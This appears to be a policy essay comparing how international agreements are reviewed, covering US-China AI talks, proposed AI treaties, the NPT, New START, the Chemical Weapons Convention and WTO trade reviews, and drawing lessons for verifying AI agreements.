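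The UN panel's yearly report could still help other reviews. An adequacy review needs an account of how the risk has changed, and each party to a commitment may bring one that suits it. The AI Office or the Council of Europe's conference could start from the panel's report instead. Whether governments accept it as a common starting point will depend partly on the largest AI powers.

### Did the United States and China meet in November?

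The United States and China have preferred to talk directly. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Officials held the first session in September as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

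Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and set a loose deadline for their next talks. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and Stan (2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*) described the next exchange in the same way.

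Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI, but this does not seem to have been the promised exchange. Five days later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the exchange as planned for November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting on 27 November and were preparing for it through their trade consultations. By 4 December there was no clear public confirmation that this meeting had taken place. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may have missed the date.

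The dialogue so far bears little resemblance to a review cycle. It is uncertain whether the meeting happened, which a published agenda and a joint statement would have made clear.

### What the two governments have promised

If American and Chinese officials wanted to review their commitments on AI, they would find three candidates.

They agreed to hold the next exchange by November. That promise is specific enough to check, although it is only a promise to talk.

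They also agreed to set up the incident channel. Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents and to share good practice in testing advanced models (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

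Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's servers and the US government learned of it. Under the EU code, the company would have five days to file a first report on the cyberattack. It is not publicly known whether the US government would have to use the channel, or by when. If it said nothing, China could complain but could not cite a rule that the United States had broken.

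The last candidate is an understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

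Even Bessent's account is ambiguous. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also reports his view that AI should not independently authorise major operations. A ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming missile without waiting for an officer's approval might violate the first version but comply with the second. A reviewer would need to know which version the presidents meant. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

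Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that there were no details about what these would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The guardrails are therefore a plan to make a commitment, with no terms to review yet.

Informal talks are arguably a reasonable way to start, because two rivals that distrust each other may be able to agree to talk long before they can agree on inspections, and an informal warning could prevent a crisis even if no rule required it. But informal talks are also easy to drop. The AI dialogue takes place within the trade consultations, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes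 linger*. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks might well stop too, even though the risks would remain. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could at least put the military understanding in writing and set a date for the next exchange.

### Review clauses in proposed AI treaties

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares several researchers' proposals for treaties that would give governments much firmer commitments to review. Most would regulate models whose training takes more than a certain amount of computation, as the EU's AI Act does. According to the proposals, such a threshold needs regular revision. As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable model with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models it was meant to cover.

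In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a threshold of 10²¹ operations, one ten-thousandth of the EU's figure. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. This is a fixed-date adequacy review, and it should be easier to conduct than a review of the whole treaty because it covers only the threshold.

A yearly meeting is useful only if the parties can agree on a new threshold. Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient every year, and one government blocks every change. A model that needs 8 × 10²¹ operations when the treaty begins would need only 10²¹ after three years, and would no longer exceed the threshold. The treaty would cover less each year even if every party attended the meetings and kept its promises.

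Even annual revision may be too slow. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argue that regulators should revise thresholds as often as "every couple of months". Governments could hardly hold a diplomatic conference that often. Domestic lawmakers have dealt with this by delegating the decision, in the EU's case to the AI Office. A treaty could similarly let a technical body adjust the threshold within agreed limits, but governments would then have to accept that foreign experts could extend their obligations.

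A 2024 proposal for a framework convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would prohibit the development of models above an "unacceptable risk" threshold "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". The ban would therefore depend on the state of safety research and have no fixed end date. Deciding when the mechanisms were adequate would be difficult with current methods. The UK's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. One cautious government could keep the ban in force for decades if the parties had to agree unanimously that the condition was met, but letting each party decide for itself would allow one reckless government to end it.

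Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. They want the structure to be able to adapt to new research. The power to pause would let the institutes act on a dangerous model between treaty meetings, but only if the model was above the threshold, so the treaty would still depend on timely revision of the threshold.

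## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: a conference every five years

The proposed AI treaties would depend on governments meeting regularly and agreeing on changes. States have tried this at eleven review conferences since 1975 under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which has 191 parties. Six of the conferences, including the last three, ended without agreement on substance, but the treaty remained in force each time.

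### The bargain and its two review clauses

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties promise in Article VI to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

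One side of this bargain is easier to check than the other. The IAEA has found six states in breach of their inspection agreements, but NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, points out that the treaty has no provisions for verifying disarmament. Article VI also sets no date for disarmament. States without nuclear weapons therefore rely heavily on the review conferences to judge whether the five nuclear-weapon states are keeping their promise.

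Article VIII.3 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), provided for one conference five years after the treaty took effect in 1970. The parties would review how the treaty was operating and whether they were achieving its purposes. A majority of them could then call further conferences at five-year intervals. The clause does not specify how a conference reaches decisions or what happens if it reaches none. A conference cannot amend the treaty by adopting a final document, because an amendment needs approval from a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, and then ratification.

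A separate provision, Article X.2, required the parties to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. This renewal review did not give them the option of ending the treaty immediately.

### How the treaty became permanent in 1995

Before the 1995 conference, the two likely outcomes seemed to be an indefinite extension by majority vote or a rolling 25-year extension by consensus, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. Even some governments that wanted a permanent treaty worried that it would lose authority if they pushed the decision through on a narrow vote.

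By the third week, Canada had collected signatures supporting indefinite extension from at least 90 parties, more than half of the total. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, then asked for consensus only that a majority for indefinite extension existed. The Acronym Institute calls this device ingenious. Governments that disliked indefinite extension could accept the statement because it was true, without having to vote for the extension itself.

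The extension was part of a package that 174 states adopted without a vote, along with principles and objectives on disarmament and non-proliferation and a resolution on the Middle East. The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Strengthening the Review Process for the Treaty* (1995), also part of the package, kept the five-yearly conferences and added preparatory meetings, normally of ten working days, in each of the three years before a conference. Conferences were to "look forward as well as back", by evaluating how states had carried out their undertakings and identifying where they should make further progress.

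Diplomats described the exchange as "permanence with accountability". In *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Hartwell and Spilman explain that states without nuclear weapons were giving up some of their leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states and wanted better ways to hold them to account. Before 1995, the states without nuclear weapons could threaten to grant only a short extension. Afterwards, the treaty would continue whatever a review conference did. The five received permanence at once, but accountability depended on later conferences, where the five would take part in every decision.

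Many have argued that the extension was conditional on the stronger review process and the disarmament objectives, but the treaty has no procedure for reversing the extension when reviews are disappointing. The argument continued in 2026. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that an early draft of that year's outcome document included the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, but that the final draft did not.

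A 25-year extension might have reopened the question of renewal in about 2020, and the states without nuclear weapons could then have threatened to withhold their support. But this would have put at risk a ban that also protects them from their neighbours, so the five nuclear-weapon states might not have believed the threat.

### One cycle, from 2022 to 2026

At the 2022 conference, the parties could not agree on substance, but they set the dates for the next review cycle, which ended in 2026, and created a working group on improving the review process (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Materials from Previous Review Conferences*, 2026). The group met nine times, and its chair produced two sets of recommendations.

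Preparatory meetings followed in Vienna in 2023, Geneva in 2024 and New York in 2025. Under a rule from 2000, the third meeting should "make every effort" to agree on recommendations for the conference. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) reports that the 2025 meeting came close to agreeing on reforms to the review process. On the last day, disputes emerged among some nuclear-weapon states, including China. The parties then gave up on both the reforms and a separate set of recommendations about the treaty's substance.

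States also submit national reports, the main written evidence for the review. *Reporting Practices in the NPT* (Hartwell, 2026) counts 41 reports from states without nuclear weapons at the 2022 conference, compared with eight at the 2019 preparatory meeting. About 186 such states belong to the treaty, so more than three-quarters did not report. Over the 2017–2022 cycle, the reports ranged from one to 44 pages. Only a few countries, notably Japan, Austria and New Zealand, reported regularly.

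The conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026 and lasted four weeks. After the opening statements, states divided into three main committees, which broadly cover disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. According to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, by the Indian think tank MP-IDSA, the committee chairs normally write draft reports on the discussions, and the president draws on them for a final document. In 2026 the president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a complete first draft on 6 May, before the committees had finished, to leave more time for negotiation.

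Delegations then negotiate over successive drafts until the last day. They adopt the outcome by consensus, so a single state can block it.

### What became of two promises

The conferences of 2000 and 2010 were successful. In 2000, the parties agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, and in 2010 on a 64-point action plan for the whole treaty. CIRGOM, a research group at Laval University in Quebec, judges that states have left both largely unimplemented, particularly the parts on disarmament.

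The first of the 13 steps called for the early entry into force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which 44 named states must ratify before it takes effect. By the 2010 conference, 35 had done so, and the conference document welcomed recent statements by Indonesia and the United States that they intended to ratify. Indonesia ratified in 2012, but the United States still has not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), Kimball counts nine holdouts, which leaves 35 ratifications, the same number as in 2010.

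The 2010 plan also called on the nuclear-weapon states to report on their disarmament work at the 2014 preparatory meeting, and encouraged them to agree on a standard form. They reported in 2014 using a common framework they had agreed beforehand. The framework doesn't require standardised data on disarmament, although Japan, Australia and other countries had asked for details such as the numbers of warheads and delivery systems. At the 2022 conference, all five reports followed the same structure, but some gave figures while others consisted mostly of general policy statements.

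A review conference can obtain a promise to report much more easily than a promise to ratify the test ban. The reporting promise had a date, and governments could keep it by writing a document whose contents they controlled. Ratifying the test ban means accepting a permanent limit on weapons development and, in the United States, winning a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Even at the 2010 conference, where the parties agreed on what to do next, they did not fully agree on how well they had kept their earlier promises. According to a note in the final document, the review of past performance was the president's responsibility and reflected what had happened "to the best of his knowledge".

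Every later conference has failed, so in their national reports states still measure their progress mainly against the 2010 plan, which is now sixteen years old.

### The blocking issues of 2015, 2022 and 2026

At the 2015 review conference, the United States blocked consensus because of a proposal for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, as Flatoff and Kimball recall in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In 2022, Russia blocked consensus because of references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Both times, a regional dispute prevented agreement on everything else, although many other delegations were also disappointed with the drafts.

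Viet tried to avoid a third failure by keeping the text short. His first draft was 13 pages long. The text then grew more detailed, and the third draft had 93 operative paragraphs, the numbered points on which states would agree. On 21 May, a day before the conference ended, he cut these to 45 (Elbahtimy, *One Day To Go*, 2026). The last draft, which delegations received around midnight, was eight pages long.

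Much of the deleted language concerned the nuclear-weapon states. Successive drafts cut or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five states, despite their other quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments. The other parties did keep support for the test-ban treaty in the text over American objections.

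An earlier draft had also called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times and for action on the risks from AI. The last two drafts mentioned only "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies".

The paragraph on Iran was the hardest to agree on. The United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards, and the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The final draft included the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", in a paragraph that Viet bracketed to show it was still in dispute. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball anonymously that the United States insisted on keeping this language. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of a passage condemning the attacks.

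*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes the choice Viet then had. He could put the draft to the conference and force any opposing state to object publicly, or he could withhold it and announce that there was no agreement. He withheld it and later told reporters, "No one [state] blocked consensus because I realized there was not consensus", adding that he had wanted to remain neutral.

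This spared Iran and the United States a public confrontation, and it may help Viet's successors persuade both to cooperate. But it also removed one of the few deterrents to blocking an agreement. Russia's objection in 2022 was public. In 2026, there was no formal objection to establish who was responsible. The American delegate blamed Iran, while Kimball considered American insistence on the Iran paragraph a key reason for the failure.

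Other disputes might have stopped the draft anyway. South Korea and Japan were unhappy that it no longer mentioned North Korea's weapons programme, and European states objected to the removal of safety principles for Zaporizhzhia. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) concludes that review conferences should not be the main place for judging active crises. It also notes that the 1985 conference reached consensus even though Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq a few years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted an agreement that year, which probably mattered more than any rule of procedure.

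### A session for each nuclear-weapon state

The most concrete proposal in the 2026 drafts would have improved the review process. States submit national reports, but the conference sets aside no session for questioning each nuclear-weapon state about its own. The draft of 21 May would have given each of the five nuclear-weapon states one plenary session at every review conference for discussion of its report. Other states would have sent questions in advance to the UN disarmament office, which would have circulated them.

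Suppose one of the five nuclear-weapon states submitted a report without any warhead numbers. Now, another government can complain in a general speech, and that state can talk about something else. In a dedicated session with written questions, everyone would notice if it didn't answer. Such peer review would make the reports harder to ignore, though it would not verify the numbers.

The five nuclear-weapon states had been reluctant to accept this, and the final draft was much weaker. It applied only to the next review cycle, dropped the requirement for "interactive discussion" and moved the sessions to a "private plenary". Elbahtimy thinks this probably meant excluding international organisations and civil society groups. Journalists would then have had to rely on diplomats' accounts of what governments had said about their arsenals.

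When the full draft failed, the United States proposed adopting the seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, and Japan supported this. Russia rejected the idea. China called it a "selective approach" to a document that countries had negotiated as a package. Chatham House names Iran as another opponent. Viet concluded that there was no consensus on this either.

China's objection is partly reasonable, because a government may accept a paragraph it dislikes only because it likes another one. But none of the seven paragraphs settled anything about Iran, and the dispute over Iran blocked them because they were packaged with the rest. By contrast, the parties had approved the dates of the next cycle and most of the procedural report one item at a time that same morning, in a meeting of about twelve minutes.

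### How much the failures matter

Elbahtimy rejects the argument that the treaty can do without agreed outcomes, which he calls "self-soothing". He argues that a treaty depends on its political authority and its parties' willingness to invest in it, and that this treaty's parties had never before failed three times in a row to agree on an outcome. Viet himself called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

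Some evidence from the conference supports this. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) reports that delegations were smaller than usual and that only four countries sent a minister to deliver their opening statement. The American delegate suggested that the review process may have lost its "relevancy". If governments stop sending people with the authority to compromise, the next failure becomes more likely.

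The European Leadership Network takes a calmer view. It cites Mexico's closing argument that a failed conference does not mean the treaty has failed, and notes that most states still meet their obligations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also stressed that the legal commitments remain. Many states without nuclear weapons were prepared to accept a final draft that neglected their priorities, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had given up on the treaty.

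The meetings also produce some information and pressure even when they end without a final document. Governments publish reports and explain their positions, and in 2026 Britain, France and the United States issued a joint statement supporting better ways to detect nuclear tests. This is useful, but the pressure has done little for disarmament. New START's expiry in February 2026 left American and Russian nuclear forces without agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and a review conference three months later could not adopt even a call for "constructive dialogue".

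On balance, the calmer reading is right that the treaty has survived its failed reviews, but it understates the harm they have done. The ban on acquiring nuclear weapons does not depend on a final document, and inspections continue without one. Judging progress on disarmament does depend on the review process, and three review conferences have ended without agreement since 2010. This has left states without nuclear weapons with little to show for the accountability they accepted in exchange for making the treaty permanent.

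The Netherlands proposed holding the next conference a year early, in 2030, with two preparatory meetings instead of three, but the parties did not reach consensus on this either. The first preparatory meeting will take place in Vienna from 10 to 21 July 2028, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026), and the conference will follow in New York in 2031. Unlike New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the NPT has no standing body of its own where the parties could take up a problem before then.

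## New START and the Chemical Weapons Convention: review between conferences

Under New START, American and Russian officials could call a meeting of a joint commission at any time to raise a problem. They also exchanged data every six months, reported most changes within days and inspected each other's bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has permanent inspectors, a review conference about every five years, and a separate procedure for updating its lists of chemicals. New START's reviews broke down three years before the treaty expired, but the CWC's parties agreed on new entries for their lists even during a bitter dispute over a nerve agent attack.

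### What the two sides told each other

New START took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. A missile counts as deployed while it is in or on its launcher.

The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains how the two governments kept track of these numbers. Each gave the other a database of its forces and facilities within 45 days and updated all of it every six months. Between updates, they had to report most changes within five days. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*, they had exchanged 21,727 notifications by spring 2021, or about six a day.

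Each side could also carry out 18 inspections a year, ten at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, and eight at places such as storage sites and test ranges. A team had to announce its arrival at least 32 hours ahead, but normally named the site only after landing. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. They could check very few missiles this way, but the hosts did not know in advance which ones, so any false figure risked being discovered.

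The Federation of American Scientists put the total at 328 inspections. The pandemic stopped inspections after nine years, and the full quota for nine years was 324, so both sides seem to have used nearly every inspection they were allowed.

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission dealt with disputes and technical problems. It first met in April 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, and had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. Either side could request an extra session and put any question on the agenda. The commission could change technical rules in the treaty's protocol without a formal amendment if the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Its work was confidential, and it made decisions by consensus. Either government could publish the other's overall totals but needed the other's consent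 to publish details of its bases or missiles.

### One missile from factory to scrap

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that Russia refused to restore START I's permanent monitoring at its Votkinsk missile plant and instead agreed to announce each missile's departure 48 hours ahead. Every missile had a unique identifier, so the United States could track, for example, a solid-fuelled mobile missile built there in 2015 for the rest of its life.

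| Date | What happens | What the United States learns |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2015 | Russia announces that the missile will leave the plant on 10 March | The missile's type and identifier, and where to point a satellite |
| 7 April 2015 | Russia reports that crews loaded it onto a launcher on 2 April | Its new base, and that Russia has one more deployed missile |
| 30 September 2015 | Russia sends its six-monthly update | The number of warheads on missiles at that base and in the whole force |
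| 20 October 2015 | American inspectors visit the base and choose this missile | The number of warheads on it |
| 2 May 2018 | Russia announces that it will start eliminating the missile on 1 June | When to watch |
| 6 June 2018 | Russia reports that the work has begun | The method, in this case burning out the fuel and cutting a hole at least a metre wide in the casing |
| 15 June 2018 | Russia reports that it finished on 10 June | That it can inspect the casing for the next 30 days |
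| 14 August 2018 | Russia may move the casing out of satellites' view | |

If the inspectors had found four warheads in October where their hosts had declared three, they could have recorded the discrepancy in the inspection report. The hosts could have added an explanation, and both sides would have signed. The United States could then have taken an unresolved case to the commission, but no outside body could have ruled on it.

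This system had a gap because the five-day rule did not cover changes in warhead numbers. If Russia had added a warhead to the missile in late October, after the inspectors left, it would not have had to report the new total until the end of March.

The commission's power to adapt the treaty was also limited. If one side believed the other was developing a new kind of strategic weapon, it could ask the commission to consider whether the treaty applied. The other side had to discuss the question but did not have to delay deployment. In 2021, Russia was developing a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and the treaty could cover them only if Russia agreed.

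### An extension without inspections

New START was due to expire after ten years, but the two governments could extend it once by up to five. The US Senate did not have to approve an extension, which helped, because President Biden took office only 16 days before the deadline. He and President Putin agreed to the full five years.

When the United States and Russia extended New START, there had been no inspections for almost a year. The two governments had paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed them. The extension set a new expiry date but no deadline for restarting inspections.

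The commission stopped meeting next; Wasil and colleagues date its last session to October 2021. According to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the United States had been ready to receive Russian inspectors since June 2022, but Russia refused an American inspection that August. Russia then postponed a session of the commission in November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In January 2023, the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty, for the first time since 2011.

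Notifications and data updates were the last to stop. On 28 February 2023, Russia told the United States that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending notifications the same day. A month later, it did not send its six-monthly data update. Putin cited Western support for Ukraine. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) also blames problems with implementation and American actions that the ministry considers contrary to the treaty's preamble. The United States regarded the suspension as legally invalid.

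The United States responded by withholding its own update in March. From 1 June it also withheld notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and declined to share data from missile test flights. It offered to reverse these steps if Russia returned to compliance, but Russia did not. The response was understandable, since Russia would otherwise have kept receiving information while giving none, but it left both sides with less information.

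The United States continued to notify Russia of missile launches, because that duty came from a separate agreement of 1988.

### What the United States could no longer confirm

Both governments said they would stay within the treaty's limits. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows how hard this became to check. The United States no longer received Russia's warhead totals or the numbers at each base and on each missile. It also stopped receiving notices of missiles going on and off their launchers, which had helped it estimate changes in the warhead count. Satellites and other intelligence sources could not fully replace this information.

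The US State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far over the limits in 2024. But it could not certify that Russia had complied, because Russia was probably close to 1,550 warheads for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded that number at times. The department did not conclude that Russia's violations threatened American national security, and it accepted that even full inspections and data would have left some uncertainty about the exact number of warheads.

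On this evidence, the limits held at least roughly for almost two years after Russia stopped providing data. The State Department could keep reviewing Russia's compliance because it had to report to the Senate every year, whether or not Russia cooperated.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The governments had used their only extension, so they needed a new treaty or an informal arrangement. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) recounts that Putin proposed in September 2025 to keep observing the limits for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied.

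On the day New START expired, Trump called it "a badly negotiated deal" that Russia was "grossly" violating, and asked for a modernised treaty, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026). A senior American official objected that the treaty had left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and said China's growing arsenal also needed attention. These were reasonable criticisms of the treaty's adequacy, but no replacement text existed, so its expiry left no binding limits. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, though neither side has the right to inspect the other's compliance.

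### Three speeds in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on one of the treaty's three lists, called schedules. The schedules determine which chemicals governments have to declare and which plants receive routine inspections. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers chemicals with little or no use outside weapons.

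Routine inspection is the fastest kind of review. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit declared plants throughout the year to check that activities there match the government's declarations. The slowest kind is a review conference, which considers how the whole treaty is working and must take account of new science.

Article XV sets out a separate procedure for changing the schedules. Any party can propose a technical change. The OPCW's director-general has 60 days to evaluate it, and the 41-member Executive Council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, it is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the parties. If a party objects, the decision goes to the next session of the conference of all parties, which tries to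 reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds vote.

### How the Novichoks got onto the list

In March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia were poisoned in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The CWC already banned the use of Novichoks as weapons, but none of them was on its schedules, so the rules for declaring scheduled chemicals did not apply to them.

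In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. The Executive Council recommended the change by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia had proposed its own list, which included other nerve agents, and the council could not agree on it in February. Russia then objected to the Western proposal within the 90 days allowed, which sent the matter to the conference.

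Russia later narrowed its proposal, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 20 months after the first proposal. Without an objection, the Western proposal would have taken effect around October 2019, so the objection probably delayed it by about eight months.

Russia could delay the change but would have struggled to block it alone, because the other parties could have called a vote. It also stood to gain from an agreement, since the conference could add the chemicals Russia had proposed. The parties only had to decide whether particular chemicals met the criteria for Schedule 1.

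The review conferences had the much harder task of assessing the treaty as a whole. The parties failed to agree on a final report in November 2018, a few weeks after the Novichok proposal, and again in May 2023. Both times, they were divided over chemical attacks in Syria and over the OPCW's role in identifying the attackers. The parties could therefore update a list while unable to agree on an overall assessment, much like the parties to the nuclear treaty.

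The Novichok case is a less impressive example of keeping up with science. A quick procedure helps only if a government is willing to start it, and the parties did not change the schedules until 2019, after someone had used a Novichok in an English city. Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, had publicly revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, five years before the CWC took effect.

### Science without inspectors

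Review conferences of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) must also take account of new science. But the BWC has no inspectors, so delegates can learn about advances in fields such as gene synthesis without finding out whether any government is using them to make weapons. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because of concerns about proprietary information, a worry that AI companies would share.

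States at the BWC's 2022 review conference created a working group to consider ways to strengthen the treaty, including compliance and verification, and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025. In December 2024, the group failed to reach consensus on new mechanisms for scientific advice and international cooperation. The next review conference is due no later than 2027, and any recommendations from the group will need consensus.

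### Counting chips and judging models

The nuclear record gives some grounds for optimism about monitoring AI agreements. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems for monitoring nuclear agreements, including New START's. These systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations, whereas some weaker, earlier systems missed major ones. However, although New START's system detected that Russia had stopped cooperating, detection was not enough to make Russia resume.

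Baker proposes starting with the specialised chips that companies use to train large models. Like missiles, these chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and identify. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 chips and later moves 20,000 of them to another site. It could report the move within five days, and inspectors could then choose a room and compare the chips in it with the declaration.

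Baker's rough calculations suggest that such inspections would cost about as much as governments already accept for nuclear inspections, or less, if the rules covered only development that needs a lot of computing power. Companies would first need affordable ways to let inspectors check chips without seeing sensitive data or software. Baker also recommends building a limited system early, because every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one.

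Counting chips would help enforce a limit on computing power, but it would not show whether a company had kept a promise about what its models can do. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, whereas testers have to try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and a more skilled team may find abilities that another missed. Baker gives the example of a rule that training must stop when a model reaches a certain level of hacking ability on an objective benchmark. The parties would have to agree on that benchmark and replace it once it stopped measuring the danger well.

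It would also be difficult to verify that a company had eliminated a model. A hole in a missile's casing shows that the missile will never fly, but inspectors who watch a company delete a model can't be sure that the company has no other copy.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and comes largely from private companies. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. That seems right for New START. Its warhead counts have no good equivalent for AI models, but governments could borrow its notification deadlines and standing commission.

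The CWC is a closer precedent for rules about capabilities. Governments could broadly prohibit releasing AI models that pose unacceptable risks, and keep a separate list of the tests that developers must run. If researchers found a new way for models to help with cyberattacks, a technical body could add a test for it without reopening the prohibition. The entries would be less precise than those in the CWC's schedules of chemicals, because a chemical either fits a listed structure or does not, while a test result depends partly on who runs the test and how.

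For the United States and China, even shared testing may be too ambitious at first. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A duty to report serious AI incidents within a fixed time would demand much less. It would resemble the 1988 agreement on missile launches, under which the United States kept notifying Russia after most of New START's exchanges had stopped.

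## The World Trade Organization's trade policy reviews

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main international agreements on trade, question one another at regular intervals about their tariffs, subsidies, licences and product standards. Each country has thousands of these measures, and they are harder to inspect than missiles. According to KEI, a group that follows intellectual property policy, the reviews began provisionally after a ministerial meeting in December 1988, and the treaty that created the WTO made them permanent. The reviews do not lead to a ruling, and members do not have to agree on a verdict.

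### Why the reviews stay separate from disputes

Annex 3 of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* sets out the Trade Policy Review Mechanism, which aims to help members follow the trade rules by making each member's policies more transparent and easier to understand. Members can discuss all of a government's trade policies and how these affect others. But the annex states that the reviews are not intended to be a basis for enforcing specific obligations or settling disputes, or to impose new commitments. A member that wants a ruling has to bring a separate case.

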